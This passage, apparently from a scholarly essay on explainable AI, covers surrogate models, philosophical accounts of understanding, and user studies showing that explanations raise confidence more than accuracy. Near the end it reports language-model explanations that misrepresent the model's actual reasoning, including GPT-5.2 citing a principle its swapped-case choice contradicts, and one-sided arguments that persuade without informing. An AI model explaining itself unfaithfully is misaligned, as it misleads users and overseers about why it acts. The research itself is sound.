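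Fleisher does not discuss a difficulty with his second and third signs, which is that they give opposite meanings to an omission. The gas law leaves out factors that don't matter, while biologists leave factors out of the bat model because they do matter and would obscure the pattern of interest. Scientists usually know which kind of omission they are dealing with, but an applicant who receives a surrogate with no mention of time in the job has no way to tell. Flagging is also supposed to work because the falsehood is so blatant that any competent user notices it, but nobody would notice anything odd about the surrogate, because it looks like an ordinary loan rule.

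What the user knows about the omissions therefore matters a great deal. *Explaining Explanations in AI* makes this point using a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided a model's properties into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match, and those for which nobody knows. In the loan rule example, anyone can sort the surrogate's properties into the first two groups, but when the surrogate approximates a neural network, a large share probably belongs in the third. The paper criticizes developers of explainable AI (XAI) for generally avoiding testing their approximations or working out where they hold, and warns that even a surrogate built for a small region can give false assurance. Fleisher considers the paper too pessimistic about scientific models, but his reply doesn't refute this criticism. Physicists know fairly well under which conditions the gas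 law fails, so the comparison with science supports only those surrogates whose failure conditions someone has also worked out.

Räz thinks people must at minimum label idealisations as idealisations, and observes that later authors often drop the label. He also notes that a simplified explanation can mislead a layperson if the expert doesn't say how it differs from the full one, but that saying so may give the layperson all the detail the simplification was meant to spare them. An expert could explain the relevant differences to each person individually, but that takes much more effort.

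To label the loan rule, the bank only has to add "this does not hold for people who have missed a payment and have been in their job for less than two years". With that label, the surrogate is no longer false, because it describes exactly how the bank treats everyone else. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives a mathematical example of restricting a rule in this way. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so that both 5 and −5 give 5. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace this with the rule "the output equals the input", which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs.

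This suggests that one can accept much of what Fleisher says and still hold that understanding requires true beliefs. Perhaps the physics student correctly believes that, within certain limits, gases behave roughly as they would if molecules did not interact. A student who thought that molecules really have no attraction for each other would understand gases less well. Similarly, a person can correctly believe that a network behaves much like a certain linear model for inputs close to their own. The linear model is a false description of the network, but the person does not have to believe it is a true one.

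### Páez on relaxing the truth condition

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) accepts that explanations in the traditional sense must be true, since otherwise chemists' old theory of phlogiston would count as a genuine explanation of burning. But he thinks nobody can discover the true causes of an opaque model's decisions, so nobody can explain those decisions in this sense. He therefore wants XAI to aim at understanding, for which he considers truth less important.

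Páez draws on two groups of philosophers. Moderate factivists require central beliefs to be true but allow errors in peripheral ones. Others, such as Catherine Elgin, who calls useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", do not require even the central beliefs to be true. A subway map illustrates what Páez has in mind. It distorts the distances between stations to be readable, but passengers could not use it if it had the wrong lines, stations or intersections.

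Many philosophers would accept this for understanding a whole subject but still insist that understanding why one thing happened requires truth. Pritchard supports them with another version of the house fire. An owner who blames vandals when the real cause was faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate the collapse of a bridge. Newtonian physics is strictly speaking false, but it would be absurd to say that the engineer therefore cannot understand why the bridge fell.

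Páez is right about the engineer, but unlike the homeowner, the engineer may well have identified the right cause, say an overloaded girder. The errors that come from using Newtonian mechanics are far too small to affect that finding. The bridge case therefore shows that a person can reach understanding with the help of a false theory, but not that the stated cause can be false too. The surrogate that penalises the young resembles the homeowner's belief about vandals because it gives the wrong cause, however often its predictions are right.

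In practice, Páez sets fairly strict requirements for a surrogate. It must fit the original model well, come with enough information about its limits, and be understandable to the people who will use it. The surrogate for the loan rule fails the second requirement until the bank adds its sentence about recent starters.

### Whether networks are already explainable

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks can be explained. They say that, on each of four standard philosophical accounts of explanation, an explanation remains an explanation however complex it becomes. On the oldest account, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Someone can explain the newcomer's refusal this way by applying the loan rule to the newcomer's details and working out that 8 − 6 is below 6. Erasmus and colleagues say that the same can be done for a network that grades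 the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The explanation would list every weight and connection in the network, together with the numbers that encode the image, and the grade would follow from these.

They admit that nobody could understand such a list. Understanding depends partly on the person, so an explanation can be too complex to understand. They think people need a further step, which they call interpretation, to turn one explanation into another that is easier to understand. This step may restrict the explanation to fewer cases, as with the absolute values, or replace a complicated function with a similar but simpler one.

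Páez replies in a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, that the claim that opaque systems are scientifically explainable is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone knows what that was, and false if it means that someone can always write down a true account of that process.

Páez argues for the second half by going through the four accounts. The first requires general laws, but a trained network is a collection of particular numbers fitted to one set of data. The second explains an event by showing that it was probable, but saying that a reliable cat detector will probably recognise a cat only repeats that it is reliable. The last two appeal to causes and mechanisms. Páez thinks a network has these only by analogy, because everything that happens in it is mathematics. The computer's circuits involve real causes,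 but he sees no way to match them to the mathematical steps.

He also argues that nobody can check which weights a network is using, because many different settings would predict equally accurately. This is unconvincing because, although the training data don't determine the weights, anyone who has the network's file can read them. For that person, the long list in the mammogram example is a true account of where the output came from, even if it contains no laws.

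Both sides think that a complete description of a network gives people no understanding and that something simpler has to take its place. They disagree mainly about which of the two deserves the word "explanation". In the bank's argument, the complete description satisfies the first premise but not the second, because no applicant could take it in. A surrogate satisfies the second but not the first. So does interpretation that works by approximation, since Erasmus and colleagues themselves require explanations to be accurate, and Rudin's objection applies to any simpler function that only resembles the original.

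Räz thinks some tension of this kind is unavoidable, because an explanation has to be graspable and rest on facts, and more of one may mean less of the other. He would not count the complete history of an output as an explanation, because nobody can grasp it. He sees two threats to objectivity. The first is that explanations become subjective if each individual decides what counts as graspable, so he compares the situation with science, where a trained community decides. The second is idealisation, which compromises the facts. Where the best available explanation is complicated or incomplete, he would rather have experts admit this than offer a simple picture that people merely find easy to grasp.

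Páez proposes judging understanding by what people can do with a model, such as answer what-if questions, repair it or exploit it. A surrogate then only has to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from Elgin. This is sensible, but truth still matters almost as much. The surrogate is wrong about recent starters, so a newcomer who trusts it will fail this test.

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees with Páez that models are mathematical objects to which causal accounts do not strictly apply, but he thinks they can still be genuinely explained. An explanation can be true about how an output depends on the input, or about how the model depends on its training data and the procedure that fitted it. For example, some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because they had been trained mostly on light-skinned faces, and more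 representative data greatly reduced the gap.

One problem for this view is that mathematical relations often run in both directions. One can calculate the established applicant's income of 40,000 from the score of 5 and the single missed payment, just as one can calculate the score from the income and the missed payment, but the score does not explain the income. Buijsman answers that a program runs its steps in order. It reads the income before it computes the score, and changing the score afterwards would not alter the income.

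Buijsman's account also offers a way to judge surrogates that doesn't depend on how often they agree with the model. The surrogate based on age gets at least 99 of the 100 decisions right, but the decisions don't actually depend on age, which the bank can check by running its program on two people who differ only in age. The surrogate without the job clause gets only 92 right, but it correctly describes how the established applicant's result depends on income and missed payments. For the newcomer, it correctly includes the effect of the missed payment but gets the size wrong, because the payment lowered the score by 6, not 3.

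## When people feel they understand a model and do not

The bank can avoid the problem with surrogates by sending only true explanations. Its argument then depends on premise 2, that the explainee takes from the explanation what it states, and does so on good grounds. People may miss something the explanation states, or read something into it that it doesn't state. The second mistake is harder to notice because it feels to them just like understanding.

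### The feeling of understanding

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists and laypeople wrongly treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is good, since bad explanations can produce the feeling and good ones may not. Trout traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that one could have predicted it. A loan applicant whose refusal letter cites "one missed payment too many" may find the decision obvious, but might have found an approval just as obvious if the letter had mentioned "only one missed payment".

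Henk de Regt thought Trout was dismissing understanding itself as "irrelevant, if not dangerous". Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that this was a fundamental misinterpretation. A person can distrust the feeling of understanding and still care whether applicants understand.

The feeling may also be a fair guide for people whose background beliefs are true, if it arises when a new claim fits what they already believe. A mechanic's sense that a diagnosis fits probably deserves more weight than a passenger's. But this gives the bank's applicants little reason to trust the feeling, because they have no true beliefs about the clause on recent starters for the letter to fit. Even people with the right background can go wrong. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists sometimes overestimate how detailed, coherent and deep their understanding is.

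### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a way to measure such overestimates, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood how 48 things, such as zips and can openers, work. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

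People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures like cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the result. Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. Someone who can name the main parts of a device tends to assume they know how it works. It is also unclear what a complete explanation would contain, whereas anyone can tell whether they have named a capital. Most people rarely have to explain a mechanism, so they seldom discover that they can't. They also overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen.

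*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The question "How does this work?" can be about either. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding of something when someone explains it to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, because people may feel that they know whatever they can look up.

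### The illusion in people who receive model explanations

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked systematically for this illusion in people who receive explanations of a model. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform. The model, a random forest that takes a vote among 100 decision trees, estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven pieces of information. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with red or blue shading to show how far each piece of information had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. They could also call up other requests and try out invented ones.

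Forty people from a university mailing list took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers with at least an undergraduate degree did the study alone online. The crowd workers first spent five minutes looking at the predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how the features might interact.

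The online group's average rating rose from 4.33 without explanations to 4.75 with them. It hardly changed after the writing (4.61) and the questions (4.63), but fell to 3.64 when people saw their results. The moderated group started at 4.60, dropped to 3.95 after the writing, and finished at 3.73. In the moderated group, 63 per cent of participants gave a lower rating at the end than when they first saw the explanations, as did 72 per cent of the online group. The moderated participants got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online participants 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86.

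People had learned something from the explanations, but less than they thought. The online participants ended up rating their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanation. Writing an explanation had exposed the illusion in the original experiments, but here it did so only in the moderated group, which also spent much longer exploring the explanations (9.8 minutes on average, against 3.8). Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who put in the effort.

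They suspect that interactions between features are part of the cause, because SHAP doesn't show them separately but includes them in each feature's single number, as in the newcomer's −4.5 for the missed payment and −1.5 for time in the job. Some participants who thought aloud remembered fragments, for example that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also had an effect.

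The experiment doesn't show that the SHAP values caused the whole overestimate, because everyone who took the test had seen them. The last drop in the ratings is less surprising than the others, since most people would rate their understanding lower after learning they got five of eight questions wrong.

### What an explanation leaves open

A drop in ratings shows that people overrated their understanding, but it doesn't show what they had misunderstood. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied these misunderstandings directly in 200 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, 79 per cent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They used two models simple enough to explain with perfect accuracy, so that no misreading could be blamed on a false explanation. Premise 1 of the bank's argument was therefore true throughout.

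Of the participants, 101 saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The other 99 saw explanations of a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. Both models predicted whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four explanations, each about a different person and disease:

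- the model itself, as an equation with a table of its weights or as a drawing of the tree
- feature importance, a bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall
- a decision surface, which maps how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary
- a counterfactual about one person's prediction

Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". For example, one statement about the bar chart was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. Participants could not infer this because the chart shows how much these measurements matter, but not in which direction.

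On the statements that the explanations settled, 85 per cent of answers were right with the decision surface, 68 per cent with feature importance, 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the model itself. On the statements they left open, participants did significantly better with the counterfactual than with the other three. Even so, only 39 per cent of their answers with the counterfactual were right, compared with the third expected from choosing at random among three answers. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

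These results count against premise 2 in both ways. Nearly half the participants misjudged what a counterfactual states, although the bank could put this type of explanation in a letter most easily. In one case, a person's glucose and BMI both had to change, and participants had to judge whether a change in BMI alone would have been enough. Participants also read a lot into the explanations, and those who scored well on the settled statements did no better on the open ones. They found the decision surface and feature importance easiest to understand, but Xuan and colleagues found these explanations the most misleading.

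Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On the settled statements, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, for all four explanations. On the open statements, those who answered incorrectly tended to be more confident, and the difference was statistically significant for feature importance and the model itself, but not for the decision surface or the counterfactual. The feeling of understanding was thus no guide to what the explanations left open, but it was a reasonable guide to what they stated, which gives some support to the partial defence of that feeling.

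Part of this overconfidence could come from the study's design. Some participants may have chosen "cannot infer" because they were unsure, which would lower the average confidence of the right answers. Less confident participants did choose it slightly more often, 1.95 times against an average of 1.88. The small difference makes this concern less serious but doesn't rule it out, because a person can be sure about one statement and unsure about the next. The study also used only one statement of each kind per explanation, so some of the differences between the explanations may be due to the particular statements.

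### "45,000 would have been enough"

Suppose the established applicant shows the newcomer the bank's letter, which says that an income of 45,000 would have been enough. Both earn 40,000 and have missed one payment, so the newcomer expects to be approved at 45,000 too. But the newcomer would then score 9 − 6 = 3 and be refused again, because a recent starter with one missed payment needs 60,000. The letter is true and the newcomer understood it; the only mistake was assuming that the bank treats people with the same income and payment record alike.

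More detail could make this mistake more tempting. The letter might include a graph of the established applicant's score against income, with a line that rises by 2 points for every 10,000 and reaches the pass mark of 6 at 45,000. The newcomer's line, which the graph doesn't show, has the same slope but lies 3 points lower, so it reaches 6 at 60,000. The newcomer would be right to infer from the graph that each extra 10,000 would add 2 points to their own score, but wrong to infer that they need an income of 45,000, and the graph doesn't show which inference is safe. In a graph of score against missed payments, even the slope would mislead them, because each missed payment lowers the established applicant's score by 3 points and the newcomer's by 6.

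For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some of the explanations the interviewees saw were individual conditional expectation curves, which show how one applicant's score changes as one feature varies. All nine assumed that the trends for one applicant would hold for others. All nine also used the size or shape of the curves to judge which features had mattered most to the applicant's current score, which the curves don't show. Seven assumed that the features changed in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones.

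The interviewees usually made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from it, rather than concluding that the information was missing. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call such explanations "leaky" because they hide details of their construction that people need in order to know what they can infer.

### Remedies

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreadings of the other. They doubt that warning people about what an explanation leaves open is enough, because it leaves open far more than anyone could list, and a warning teaches people nothing more about the model. In their example, a person who learns that cholesterol contributed most to a prediction of heart attack risk may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would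 be enough. A counterfactual that combines lower blood pressure with more exercise corrects this. The counterfactual alone might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the first explanation corrects.

They also give a formula for choosing pairs. If H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, and I(X;Y) is the amount it shares with the first, then the second adds

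IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y).

The pair with the largest gain may not be the best, because people can't connect two explanations that have nothing in common. There is no single agreed way to calculate H, so the formula is more a way of thinking about pairs than a measurement. This paper also did not test the pairs on people.

The 2026 interviews give some reason to doubt that a second explanation is enough. When the nine interviewees saw three explanations side by side, they had all the information they needed to answer the questions, but they tended to keep using the one they liked best and treated the others as confirmation or ignored them. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. It gave people the right information but didn't tell them why their first inference was wrong.

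Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi then ran an online experiment with 316 people, who saw either SHAP attributions or curves for the credit card model. Some had only the explanation and a short note about it. Others could question a chatbot that told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and why. For the rest, the chatbot, called Explanation Navigator, gave the same warning and then showed another explanation that did answer the question. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". People got the following shares of those six right:

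| Explanation | No chatbot | Warning | Warning and another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements. People using Explanation Navigator also did better on the four questions that the explanation did answer, by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation, which suggests that it did not simply teach them to choose "cannot tell" more often. Even with the best remedy, though, more than a third of the answers to the other six questions were wrong. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without. Those with a chatbot took the test straight after using it, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. No group in the experiment received another explanation without the warning, so the evidence that the warning is necessary comes from the nine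 interviews.

The warning alone made people rate the SHAP attributions as less detailed. This may be a good sign, because they had probably noticed that something was missing.

The bank could apply both parts of the remedy in two sentences: "An income of 45,000 would have been enough for you in your present job, but not necessarily for anyone else. A person with your income and payment record who started their job last year would have needed 60,000." The first sentence should stop someone new to their job from relying on 45,000, and the second gives them the right figure.

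Another remedy is to test people and show them the results, as Chromik and colleagues did. Their participants became less confident, and 85 per cent of the moderated group and 69 per cent of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. But the researchers didn't test them again, so the study can't show whether their understanding of the model improved afterwards.

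### Explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examined whether such explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Judging whether an answer is right is different from understanding the model, but participants also reported whether they felt they understood how the model had reached its answer.

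Palod and colleagues asked five groups of 25 high school graduates to judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it. They define false trust as the share of a person's accepted answers that are wrong.

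| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Felt it helped them understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

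Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The reasoning trace led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, by about 4 points, which is about four judgements in groups this small. They report no significance tests in the main text. Arguments on both sides did best overall, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

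Explanations helped most when participants did not already know the solution. Those who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7 per cent of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 58.9 per cent when they also saw the reasoning trace. Those who thought they might solve it with more time improved from 47.4 to 64.0 per cent when they saw arguments on both sides. Participants who said they knew the solution judged 80 per cent of the answers correctly with the answer alone, and no explanation improved on that.

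People most often felt that the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, on instructions to defend the answer, so they couldn't have learned from it how the first model got there. The reasoning trace got the lowest rating, even though it came from the model that gave the answer.

People accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were less accurate when they found the trace helpful, with 56 per cent correct compared with 67 per cent. Some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer, so finding it helpful may not have caused their mistakes. Either way, finding a trace helpful was poor evidence that they had judged the answer well. Similarly, in another 2026 experiment, on predicting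 a model's outputs, explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

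## Whether explanations help people predict what a model will do

The bank concludes that its explanation gives the applicant understanding. Researchers can test a conclusion like this without settling any of the premises, by comparing how well people do a task with and without the explanation. In most of these experiments, people predict a model's outputs. An older, stricter version of the idea is that a machine should teach people to do its task better.

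### Learning from a machine

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three increasingly demanding criteria for machine learning, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises. Weak machine learning requires only that a system predict better as it gets more data. Strong machine learning also requires the system to express what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as written rules. Ultra-strong machine learning further requires that users understand these rules and their consequences, and as a result perform better than someone who has studied only the training data.

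The bank's rule meets the second criterion because anyone can read it. To test the third, the bank could give its past records to two groups of trainee loan officers, show the rule to only one group, and ask both groups which new applicants will repay. This comparison is demanding because the trainees without the rule might find something just as good in the records.

The criteria drew on Michie's idea that human comprehension is limited to a "human window" set by the brain's limited capacity for computation and storage. According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), a system can represent its knowledge internally in any way, as long as it can communicate the "how" and "why" in a form that fits the window.

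*Learning to Play* (2026) judges that most modern machine learning, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo, meets only the weak criterion. People may still learn from such systems if researchers help. Schut and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2025 that chess grandmasters had learned concepts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated ultra-strong learning experimentally in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces rules in formal logic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that participants could not reliably work out a relational concept (one about how things are related, like "grandparent") from examples alone, but could apply the system's definition to new cases.

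*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), by Muggleton, the computer scientist Lun Ai and others, also looked for harmful effects. People learned simple two-player games either alone or with the help of machine-learned rules. Compared with learning alone, the rules led to significantly better play if they fitted a "cognitive window" and significantly worse play if they did not. The window takes into account both how complicated a rule is to state and how much work it takes to apply.

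Even a correct explanation can be worse than none, probably because people trying to follow an unwieldy rule have less attention left for the game. A bank could fairly safely send applicants its entire rule, since the rule is short, but sending a list of several hundred exceptions might leave them worse at predicting its decisions than sending nothing.

What people learn first also matters. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background merge sort, a method that repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Participants ordered pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance scale that compared two at a time. Those who learned to merge before they learned to sort did better than those who learned in the opposite order. Participants also rediscovered divide-and-conquer strategies, and explanations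 from machine-learned rules helped people adapt their strategies and perform better.

Ai and colleagues use "comprehension" narrowly to mean how accurately people handle new cases after studying examples and a machine-learned program. This measure works well if the program has learned the task correctly, as a sorting program can, because a person who masters the program then masters the task too. If a model makes mistakes, a person can learn to predict its outputs without learning to do the task well. For example, a loan officer might know exactly whom the bank's rule will approve but have little idea who will repay.

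### How to measure prediction

Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can work through its calculations. Researchers also use "simulatability" for how well people can predict a model's outputs, whether or not they calculate anything. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) is the usual reference for experiments in which people predict outputs with and without explanations. Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) draws on that paper to distinguish two tasks.

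In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for a changed version of that input. For example, the applicant might see their own refusal and the explanation "an income of 45,000 would have been enough", and then predict what the bank would have decided if their income had been 50,000.

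People can get many predictions right without an explanation, so the number that matters is the improvement. The simulatability gain is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

A gain of 4 percentage points is more impressive if people could have improved by only 5 than if they could have improved by 50. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

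normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose that an explanation raises the accuracy of people's predictions from 65.73 to 69.51 per cent, a gain of 3.78 points. Without the explanation, 34.27 per cent of the predictions were wrong, so the normalised gain is 3.78 / 34.27, or about 0.11. This means the explanation removed about a ninth of the errors. A normalised gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean no benefit, and a negative value would mean that the explanation misled people.

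The normalised figure is easy to misread, because the same gain of 3.78 points would count as 76 per cent if accuracy had started at 95 per cent. Mayne and colleagues point out that it also becomes unstable when few errors are left to remove. It is best to report both the normalised figure and the gain in points.

Both also depend on which questions people are asked. The sentence about 45,000 will probably help if the bank tests people only on applicants with at least two years in their jobs, but it may mislead them if the test uses applicants who started their jobs recently and have one missed payment.

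### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised confidence far more than accuracy. GPT-4, a language model, answered yes/no questions that require unstated factual reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" It explained its answers either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying the answer afterwards.

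The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often but knew little about explainable AI. In the first phase, they saw a question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, they also saw an explanation. They were asked to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

The explanations raised overall accuracy from 0.614 to 0.634, removing about 5 per cent of the errors. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 65 per cent of the largest possible increase.

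Hong and Roth used seven kinds of follow-up questions, with 100 questions of each kind. Language models wrote three of the sets freely, and the other four came from specific types of edit:

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
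| Assumption reversed ("if there were a president instead of a king…") | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Quantity or degree changed ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% | +2 |

On two kinds of question, people who had read the explanation still scored below 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing between two possible answers. When the follow-up question reversed an assumption, the explanation often didn't cover the new condition. One participant pointed out that an explanation was based on the assumption that "all conditions align", but the follow-up had changed one of them.

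According to the abstract, explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for humans as well as for language models. This is too strong for the human results, since accuracy fell for one kind of question and stayed the same for another. The results section's description, "modest and uneven", is more accurate. The overall gain was roughly 14 correct predictions out of 700, or 2 percentage points. If one treats all the predictions as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gain. This calculation is crude, because each person made many predictions and the two phases used the same questions, but it suggests that the true effect could easily be zero. Seeing the questions a second time might also have helped a little, even without an explanation. Hong and Roth acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect small effects reliably.

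Confidence rose much more than accuracy, and its rise is harder to attribute to chance. Participants' written comments suggest how confidence could rise without much gain in accuracy. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned that American schools provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to the follow-up. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous and gave up a correct prediction.

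*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on explanations of a model that estimates house prices. The 236 participants, recruited online, were assigned to four groups. One group got no explanations and another got SHAP scores. The third got point counterfactuals, which give one specific set of changes that would lower the model's estimate by 50,000 euros. The fourth got interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature. A bank using intervals, for example, might tell a loan applicant that any income between 45,000 and 55,000 would have been enough.

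In the first 20 trials, people saw a house's features, the model's estimate and any explanation, and then estimated the true price. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. In the next 20 trials, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and what the model would predict. No group was significantly better than the others at either. After each of these trials, everyone saw the true price and the model's prediction, so people without explanations could also learn from examples how the model made predictions. This may have hidden a small benefit of the explanations.

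Röber and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that interval explanations clearly improve understanding of the model and are superior to the other types. The interval group estimated prices better than the group with no explanation, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly. Estimating prices with the model's estimate in view is a useful skill, but a person could have it by relying on a fairly good estimate. Intervals made no significant difference when people had to predict the model's output, which is a more direct test of whether they understood it.

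The interval group also chose to rely on the model more often in a final block of 30 trials, though only when all ten features were visible. This was reasonable because people tended to make larger errors on their own. Relying more on a bad model would have been harmful, but the experiment did not vary the model's quality.

### When language models make the predictions

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead give the explanations to language models and score the language models' predictions. The largest positive result comes from this kind of experiment.

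Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Both cases in a pair came from the same dataset, and the datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model would then predict the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age and blood pressure. Most earlier experiments had changed only one detail at a time or had a language model generate the changes, which could produce medically impossible patients.

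Explanations from each of the 18 models raised prediction accuracy, by an average across five predictors of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This was a normalised gain of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The normalised gain varied greatly between topics, from 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas to 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

Some explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 15.1 and 12.9 per cent of cases for two very small models, and in 5.8 to 8.8 per cent for the other eight models listed. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would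 go straight again.

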